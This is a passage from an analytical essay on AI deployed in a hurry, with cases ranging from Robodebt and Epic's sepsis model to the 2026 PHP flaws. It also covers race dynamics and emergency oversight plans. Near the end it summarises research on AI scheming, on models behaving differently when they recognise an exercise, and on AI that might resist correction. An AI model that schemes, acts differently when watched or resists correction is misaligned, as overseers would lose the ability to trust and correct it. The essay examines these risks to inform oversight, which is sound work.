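Even an excellent evaluation may not change the decision to use a system. Most of what people outside the police know about how the Cardiff and Paris systems performed comes from evaluations. In Cardiff, the evaluation led to a new algorithm, but the force never made its continued use of the cameras depend on the findings. In Paris, Parliament asked for a report without saying what result would end the trial. Wynants and colleagues warned about COVID-19 models from April 2020 onward, but they could not stop anyone from using the models.

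Togo did better because the researchers who tested the model were also helping the government choose a method, and they had results before the first payment. In the other cases, either the people with the relevant knowledge had no power to act on it, or the decision-makers were not required to act.

A court and an evaluator together achieved more than either did alone. The Cardiff researchers didn't have the money to test whether the software worked equally well for all ethnic groups. After the judges ruled that the force had a duty to find out, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software for bias.

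### Cause or occasion?

Police forces, ministries and suppliers often wanted these systems before the tournament was scheduled or the emergency began. A sceptic can therefore argue that the event was an opportunity to deploy them rather than the reason for doing so.

France provides the best evidence for this view. Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes had bought camera software before the Olympic law, and in 2019 the data protection regulator CNIL had approved a trial by the railway company SNCF of software that follows people without biometric data. A contract that the state signed with the security industry in 2020 already included plans for a budget to secure the Games and other big sporting events. The government's legacy programme for the Games mentioned using the technology at future events in France and abroad. London's underground railway tested AI on live camera images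 from October 2022 to September 2023 without an Olympics to prompt it.

If the demand was already there, the software might have spread without the Games, which makes the renewals of the French law weaker evidence for a ratchet than they seem. Still, the Games helped officials pass a provision similar to one drafted in 2021 that had not become law.

The Games also brought scrutiny. Cities that bought the software earlier had a doubtful legal basis and no duty to publish an evaluation. In December 2024, CNIL ordered the interior ministry and six municipalities to correct their use of BriefCam, a program for searching recorded video. The ministry had sent some required compliance documents years after it started using such software, and had not yet sent others. BriefCam's use was not tied to an event deadline, and it was reviewed later than the Olympic cameras.

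Whether the event was the cause is less uniform across the other cases, because an event can affect whether an authority uses a system at all, when it does, and how well anyone checks it first. The pandemic was plainly the reason England and Togo used their systems at all. England would have had no grading formula if exams had gone ahead, and Togo would have had no emergency payments to distribute without lockdowns. Epic's Deterioration Index was already in use, and the pandemic only extended it to new patients.

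The police in Cardiff wanted facial recognition anyway, but the final determined when they used it. The date still mattered, because with another six months they could have collected better photographs and tried a higher threshold. The idea of scoring people by their likeness to militants predated the war in Gaza, but if the officers are right, the war led the army to stop checking the scores properly. American units had started using Claude before the war with Iran began. The summit may have determined the week of Lucie's release. Competition from Google brought GPT-5.2 forward by three weeks at most, if at all. In West Bengal, the Election Commission created most of its own time pressure by choosing to revise the roll just before a vote.

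Most of these events did not create the demand for the technology. Their clearest effect was to shorten the time available for testing. Finding out how much that matters requires looking at systems deployed without such an event.

### Robodebt

Australia faced no emergency when it introduced Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare overpayments that ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The software did simple arithmetic and was not AI. It averaged a person's income from tax records over the fortnights of the period and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

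Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. When people could not explain such a difference, the government decided they owed it money. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia held that ministers and senior officials should have known the method was unreliable, since many people on benefits have casual or irregular work.

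Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission, a later public inquiry, on how the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A paper for ministers in February 2015 repeated that the law would have to change. By 3 March, a new version said no legislation was necessary and left out the word "averaging". The proposal went through Cabinet "with remarkable speed" and into the May budget, as the main part of a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

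The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge in 2026 also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

The scheme had many formal safeguards. By the end of 2016 it had drawn heavy public criticism, and an administrative tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases before the government abandoned the method. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry, quotes Commissioner Catherine Holmes on "how rushed its implementation was". She also found that the ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the tribunal had not hindered the scheme. The tribunal's rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended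 systems for publishing important first-level rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that every new policy proposal include any legal advice on whether the law had to change, a requirement that might have stopped Robodebt in March 2015.

In 2020 the government agreed to settle a class action for A$112 million, on top of refunding what it had collected, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents about what officials had known. These contributed to a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which the court approved in June 2026.

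The budget was also a deadline, and a defender of the view that events cause premature deployment could point to it. But it comes every year, and the government could have left the measure for the next one. If a government can rush a scheme like this for an ordinary budget, then a World Cup stands out more for its visibility than for any special danger.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems released its sepsis model in 2018, two years before the pandemic. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

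The best-known outside test appeared three years later. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to a summary by NHLBI, the American heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. That means 843 of the roughly 6,900 stays with alerts involved sepsis, a precision of 12%.

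According to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but he objected to the company's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and was not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a warning after that may be correct but of little use.

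Epic responded to the criticism with a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with each set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
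| Precision, lowest to highest site | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site but still produces many false alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study from another group, found about 24 false alerts for each true one when it counted every prediction separately.

Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, although the supplier had acted on the published evidence within about a year. Some may have had reasons, such as the work of adjusting the new model to their own patients. Neither a deadline nor an emergency explains the delay. A hospital can keep running its existing alerts, however poor, without anyone having to make a decision.

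### Famous failures and quiet refusals

Robodebt and the sepsis model prove that premature deployment can happen without an event. They cannot show that events make no difference, because both became well known by failing. Testing that would require comparing the failure rate of systems deployed for events with the rate for all other systems, and nobody has measured either.

News coverage is poor evidence of whether events cause premature deployment, because journalists watch events more closely. Suppose, for illustration, that authorities deploy 100 systems for events and 1,000 in ordinary times, and that 20% of each group are premature. Journalists find 15 of the 20 premature systems at events, but only 10 of the 200 elsewhere. Events would then account for three-fifths of the premature systems in the news, even though the rate is 20% in both groups.

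Systems that worked are also hard to find, as are systems that somebody decided not to use. When a regulator or a cautious engineer stops a deployment in the planning stage, there is usually nothing for the public to see. The French trial is a rare case where decisions not to use a system are visible. The law let municipal police use the software, but only Cannes chose to take part. The other municipalities may have been cautious, or short of money or time, and no one wrote reports about why they stayed out. The table above therefore probably undercounts the safeguards that worked best.

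Selection could also bias the comparison the other way. Events attract researchers and money for evaluation, so their failures come to light sooner. The public had figures from the Cardiff final within a year, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years. On this evidence, events probably shorten testing, but it does not follow that AI is safer when introduced without a deadline.

### Operation Warp Speed

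In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop and produce COVID-19 vaccines, with the first doses due by January 2021. It is the best evidence that people can meet a deadline like that without skipping the main tests.

Vaccine developers normally go through three phases of human trials, each with more volunteers than the last, and pause between phases to study the results. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes how companies saved time by running the phases partly in parallel. One company reviewed its second-phase data in three weeks instead of the six months it would normally take. All the companies still collected early safety data from a small group before they began large trials.

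Factories also started large-scale production while the trials were still running. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been worthless, so the government took on some of the financial risk. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. It also backed six candidates that used three different technologies, so one failure would not have ended the programme. Without this spending, the programme would have had to cut back on testing to move as fast.

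The review was incomplete. At least half of the companies had not finished certain animal studies before they gave the vaccine to people, and one did not take the time to find the lowest dose that would work. A licence application typically includes at least six months of safety data, but the first two authorizations relied on a median of about two months. The shorter period was chosen because most side effects of vaccines appear within six weeks. Trials can still miss rare ones, and by January 2021 there had been more than 20 suspected cases of severe allergic reaction.

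The FDA kept its two-month standard despite election pressure. It published the standard on 6 October 2020, four weeks before the presidential vote. Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) reports that the White House had wanted lower standards and was pushing for an authorization before Election Day. WHYY's *FDA publishes vaccine guidelines opposed by White House* adds that the White House had tried to block the guidelines. The FDA authorized both vaccines in December, after large trials had shown about 95% efficacy for each.

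In this case, a safeguard changed the decision. Before the results arrived, the FDA had said what evidence it wanted, and it could refuse a product that fell short. The evaluators of the French cameras had no pass mark to apply and no power to refuse the cameras.

AI projects could copy much of the schedule. A city or a hospital can install software, train staff and write procedures while the tests are still running, and throw the work away if the results are bad. Throwing away that work costs far less than throwing away vaccines. Projects can also test software alongside normal work. When the four health systems switched to Epic's new sepsis model, they kept the old one calculating scores in the background. They could not run both models silently because their staff already depended on the alerts, which is a good reason to do such a test before anyone relies on the software.

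Other conditions are harder to reproduce. A vaccine dose is the same everywhere, but to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set Epic's new model to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a trial of an AI system in one place is weaker evidence about how it will work in the next. The vaccine trials also had thousands of participants exposed to the virus because of the pandemic. But cameras that look for weapons or bombs may run through a whole tournament without a real case, so testers have to stage them. Most AI systems also have no regulator like the FDA that must approve them before use.

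A more basic problem with general-purpose models is that there is no agreed result to measure. A vaccine trial counts infections, and a sepsis alert turns out to be right or wrong within days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) points out that advanced AI has no equivalent of aviation's long record of accidents and known faults, and that tests for dangerous abilities cannot cover failures nobody has thought of. This point is sound, but the paper uses it to argue for limits on the computing power available for training, which needs much more support. A developer with Warp Speed's money could run all its tests at once and still not know whether it had tested for the right thing.

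## Advanced AI in a future emergency or race

In an emergency, a government may have to decide whether to use an advanced AI system that nobody knows how to test thoroughly. Suppose malicious software is spreading through a national electricity grid and knocking out a substation every two minutes. The engineers need ten minutes to work out which lines to disconnect. The grid company has an AI system that could do this in seconds, but has only used it for planning. Somebody will suggest giving the system control of the grid for the night.

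### Would the pattern recur?

The argument that such a decision could end very badly has four premises. An emergency makes delay more harmful, so officials accept less review. AI works faster than people. The authority that officials grant for the emergency stays in place afterwards. Finally, a mistake with a very capable system may be impossible to reverse.

The pandemic and the war in Gaza support the premise about delay. Hospitals used Epic's index on COVID-19 patients before they had checked it, and Israeli officers say the army stopped checking Lavender's lists properly when it wanted more targets. But delay often did less harm than people assumed, because a quick test was possible, as in Togo. The grid company can't run a quick test once the attack has begun, so any useful test has to happen before then.

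Speed also appealed to the Israeli army, if the officers' account of Lavender is right. It mattered little at the Paris Olympics, where plenty of people were already keeping watch. More capable AI would speed up many more tasks, including planning and research, so fewer institutions would have enough people to do without it.

Emergency authority lasted in some of these cases and ended in others. France's permission for camera software expired but was later restored in a wider form. England dropped its grading formula in four days, and most hospitals soon stopped needing AI to diagnose COVID-19. The Pentagon removed Claude but continued to use AI by turning to other companies' models. If the AI system saved the grid, its supporters would have a strong argument for leaving it in control, and the engineers would get less practice doing the work themselves.

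The past cases provide the least evidence about irreversible mistakes. Some of the harm was permanent, since people died in the wars and voters in West Bengal missed an election, but in every case people could still switch the software off. None of the systems is known to have resisted, and only Claude's role in Maven showed dependence, in a mild form. Judging whether a future system might resist correction, or become impossible to do without, requires evidence about AI itself. Someone who doubts that evidence can accept everything in the earlier cases and still reject the conclusion.

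The argument holds even if a typical emergency does not end in disaster. If each of ten emergencies had an independent 5% chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 40%. If the chance were 0.1% each time, the chance of at least one would be about 1%. No one can tell from the past cases which of these figures is closer to the truth.

### A model of the race

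Emergencies are not the only reason to hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of several teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, c, which is its skill at building AI. It chooses a level of *safety*, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

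score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner builds the AI, so only its safety level, s, matters. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The last term is *enmity*, e, which measures how much a team would hate to lose. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

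Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Team A has 0.8 and Team B has 0.5, so A leads by 0.3. Enmity is 1. If A takes every precaution, its score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. B can beat that by setting its own safety just below 0.7. B prefers a nearly 70% chance of success to a victory for A, which it values at nothing, so it cuts its precautions. A has to respond by cutting its own. A is secure only when its safety has fallen to 0.3, because B could then catch up only by taking no precautions at all, which makes a disaster certain. In general:

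leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

The leader, A, sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, or takes every precaution if the lead is greater than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, A's safety is 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. At an enmity of 0.5, A's safety is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. B could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so. B values A's success at 0.5, and a 60% chance of that is worth at least as much to B as winning with so little safety.

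A wins either way. B makes the race dangerous just by being close behind, even though it never builds anything.

The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
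|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less rivalry always reduces the danger, and in this table more teams always increase it. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, which Armstrong and colleagues summarise as danger growing with knowledge. As they acknowledge later, this pattern does not always hold. At an enmity of 0.5, teams that already know their own capability become safer when they also learn their rivals'. A weak team that cannot see its rivals' capability takes risks in case they are ahead, whereas a team that knows it has a clear lead does not need to.

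The danger also depends on how much a team gains by taking risks with safety. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, skill matters more than risk-taking, and the chance of disaster for two fully informed teams at an enmity of 1 drops from 67% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest favouring research methods that offer little reward for doing so, as well as building trust and merging teams.

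### Does safety always slow a team down?

In the model, every precaution slows a team down. A reader commenting in *ai arms race*, a collection of LessWrong forum posts, objects that a team's AI may need some safety to be effective at all. For example, releasing the French chatbot Lucie before its training was finished brought no benefit. Much of the training that makes an AI follow instructions also makes it more useful to customers, so companies have a commercial reason to do it.

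This weakens the model for faults that customers notice, but not for faults that appear only in rare conditions or long after release, because a company loses no sales by ignoring those. Safety work that raises capability can also bring a more powerful system into use sooner, and a team with better precautions may respond by moving faster, as a driver with better brakes might.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which teams repeatedly choose between safe and fast development. If a team can win soon, those that ignore safety tend to do better, at society's expense. In a long race, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions, because the technology's benefits outweigh the likely setbacks. Because the results depend so much on the length of the race, a rule that suits one race can do harm in another.

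Neither model can estimate the real chance of disaster. The percentages in the table follow from assumptions nobody has measured, including that there is a single winner and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues do explain how careful people could end up in a dangerous race without anyone wanting one. OpenAI's "code red" resembles their account of a company that reacts to a rival's visible progress, although there is no proof that OpenAI cut its safety tests in response.

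### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent emergency shows how AI can create time pressure and what people can do about it. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about three-quarters of websites, released urgent fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

A developer came across one of the problems in 2024, before AI did, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody could find a practical way to attack it, and every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking software built on PHP. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled for months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

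On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif, which used a language model, each reported that attackers could exploit the flaw. Another firm, Wiz, reported the same later that month, using its own AI research tool and models from Google and OpenAI. The PHP developers then spent ten weeks preparing a fix in secret.

The developers planned to publish the fix on 22 October, but details leaked two days earlier. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of a working attack. According to the Foundation, the software company Chainguard then released the fix before the agreed time. The developers moved their own release forward by a day.

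Experts feared that attackers would use AI to work backwards from the published fix to the flaw before most sites had updated. In AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026), the security researcher Costin Raiu predicted the "mass compromise of every vulnerable web server on the internet". The Dutch cybersecurity agency took its website offline, and the Internet Archive closed briefly. Britain ordered dozens of official sites offline (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*), and Japan's banks also went offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

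The mass compromise did not happen in the first days. On 23 October, dozens of experts said that no attack had succeeded, according to Greig's (2026) *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*. Most of the attack programs in circulation worked only in laboratory conditions, because ordinary servers place data at unpredictable addresses in memory. One security company had found a way around this protection but knew of nobody else who had. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported successful attacks, though not on a mass scale.

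The first days were quiet because the flaws were hard to exploit, not because people updated quickly. By 22 October, about a million PHP services ran a fixed version and more than 41 million ran an affected one. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the response was an overreaction. Given what people knew on 21 October, closing a website for a few hours was a sensible precaution, because it did much less harm than letting an attacker take over the server. Closing it for weeks would have been harder to justify.

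### Did the emergency speed up the use of AI?

The PHP team was already using AI before the emergency. Earlier in 2026 it had worked with a partner to scan PHP with Claude Mythos, and it later added an OpenAI tool to check reports and attacks. A week before the emergency, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explained that a team member had to read each report and try to reproduce it before giving a verdict. On the day of the release, the PHP Foundation said a person still made every decision and worked on every patch. There is no sign that the team relaxed its review of AI because of the deadline.

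AI-assisted research had put the team under slower pressure by greatly increasing the number of reports it received. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. That volume is a good reason to use AI to sort reports, and its mistakes are fairly easy to catch because a person can test whether the attack works.

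Slower options also remained available. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 26 October that another flaw would not get an emergency fix. This was probably the flaw described in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). That flaw became public on 23 October and was due to be fixed on 19 November. The developers were willing to leave a serious flaw open for almost four weeks while attackers could read about it.

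On 19 November, PHP patched seven critical flaws, and one of the patches completed the October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Releasing the October fix a day early probably didn't make it incomplete, since the developers had worked on it for ten weeks. Repairing PHP was difficult, and a patch written by AI in an hour would have needed the same checks.

The electricity grid is a harder case because a government can take a website offline, but shutting down the grid would cause some of the harm the attacker wants. The AI that examined PHP was also only looking for flaws, and did not control the world's web servers at the time.

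### Who should decide?

In November 2026, AI companies argued in public about how much control people should give up to AI. Axios (2026), in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI's Sam Altman defended keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

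Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, differs from letting it govern society. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but an emergency would blur it. A system given the task of disconnecting power lines would also have to make the political choice of whether a hospital or a water plant loses power first, unless somebody had decided this beforehand. A few such tasks together could amount to running a country for a night, even if no official ever decided to hand over authority.

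Putting a person nominally in charge would not solve the problem. A grid engineer who had to confirm a disconnection every few seconds would approve them without properly reviewing them, like the officials who signed voter notices in West Bengal. People can keep real control over a system this fast only by setting its limits beforehand and being able to stop it.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He said nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

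The G20 is a sensible place to try, because both the United States and China belong to it. But almost any government can sign up to "human control". The compact would restrain an army or a power company in an emergency only if it defined how much time and information a person needs to count as being in control. Countries can help each other avoid accidents by sharing news of them, but the race model gives one reason to be careful about disclosing breakthroughs, because the news can make bitter rivals hurry.

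### The case for moving fast

Waiting can also kill people. Suppose a new disease kills 1,000 people a day, and an AI system designs a treatment that would probably halve that number. Delaying it for a 30-day review would lead to about 15,000 more deaths. If there were a 1% chance that the treatment itself would kill 100,000 people, and reviewers would certainly discover this, the review would save 1,000 lives on average. On those figures, the health ministry should start using the treatment at once.

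The ministry could reduce the risk further by treating a few hundred patients first, because doctors would see some of the harm before it spread. But if a mistake could kill 100 million people and nobody could stop it once it had begun, even a 1% chance of it would mean a million deaths on average, far more than the delay would cause. The argument for speed is therefore very strong when people can limit the damage and weak when they cannot, even if the emergency is equally severe.

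Defenders may also need the best AI first. Criminals do not wait for a legal assessment, so a defender with an older model could lose to an attacker with a newer one. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did. The dates give this claim limited support: the flaws were reported in August, and the first attack attempt that Amazon noticed was on 17 October. Early access, as with Mythos, gave defenders a real advantage. It helps people less if they cannot or will not install a fix, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get one.

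Refusing to use AI can also be risky. In Togo, the alternatives to AI would have missed more of the poorest people. If the attack on the grid is about to cut power to every hospital, using an untested system might be less dangerous than waiting ten minutes for people to decide.

Crises often lead to better rules. The Bridges case in Cardiff forced the police to test their software for bias. The PHP security team has begun to change its procedures so that it can decide by majority, and the Foundation says a stalled fix would now reach its leaders much sooner. An optimist can reasonably expect the first serious accident with advanced AI to produce strong controls, but institutions can learn from that accident only if it is small enough to recover from, and people disagree about whether it would be.

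### Preparing before the emergency

Both sides have reason to want procedures agreed on before an emergency. The grid company and its regulator could decide now that the AI system may disconnect lines on a fixed list for up to 12 hours, that two named officials must approve this, and that engineers keep a manual switch the software cannot override. The company could then test the system for that job. If it failed, everyone would know before the attack not to use it.

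Existing exemptions, such as Article 46 of the AI Act, mostly set out who may approve a system in a hurry. A good emergency plan would also specify what evidence the system needs and what to do if that evidence is missing. A plan can help even if it fails. The agreement to keep the PHP flaws secret broke down, but it still helped because a fix was nearly ready when they leaked. The main danger is that a plan makes an exceptional step feel routine, and officials then use the system in an ordinary storm.

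Limits on scope held in France during the Games, although they got in the way of testing. For the grid, the most useful limit would be technical. An engineer can connect the software to some switches but not to those that supply the hospitals, which protects the hospitals even if officials change their minds.

Automatic expiry protects less than it seems to, as the French renewals showed. A better rule would end the permission unless the AI met a preset standard in an independent test. Even then, the company could let the permission expire only if its staff could still run the grid without the AI.

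The best reason for drills is to check whether a company is becoming dependent on its AI system. Every few months, the engineers could switch the system off without warning and measure how long they need to take over. A steadily growing time would be a sign of dependence. Drills are less informative about the AI itself, because a model that recognises an exercise may behave differently in a real attack. They are also expensive, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to hold them less often.

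None of this covers AI that a company uses only for its own work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, where they could speed up the development of their successors. A company might keep its best system to itself to increase its lead. Stix and colleagues worry mainly about two risks. An AI could secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend, which is known as *scheming*, and could pass those goals on through its research. A company could also gain enormous power before the public or the government noticed.

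Stix and colleagues recommend testing for scheming before internal use begins, strict rules on who may use the system and for what, and two oversight bodies inside the company. They also recommend that companies tell selected officials what their internal systems can do and prepare emergency procedures with governments. Such controls have precedents in American and European law, which already restricts some work with dangerous germs and new chemicals before any product goes on sale. Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 passed and proposed AI laws and found that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover internal use, so lawmakers may not always need to write new ones.

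The recommendations from Stix and colleagues are weak on enforcement because they are addressed to the companies, and an oversight board appointed by a company in a race would face the same pressure as its managers. The most valuable measure is telling the government what a system can do, because officials can then ask for a test or prepare for an accident. It could also tempt the government to demand the system for itself in a war.

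Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a more drastic measure, a "pause button" that would let governments stop the largest training runs. Their plan includes chips with built-in limits, a global register of their owners, and licences to use them in large numbers. They accept that some of the hardware is not ready, and that any limit on computing power becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Governments would have to build all this before they needed it. A pause could slow a race between developers, but it would not help the engineers decide what to do about the grid, because the company has already trained the system it wants to use.
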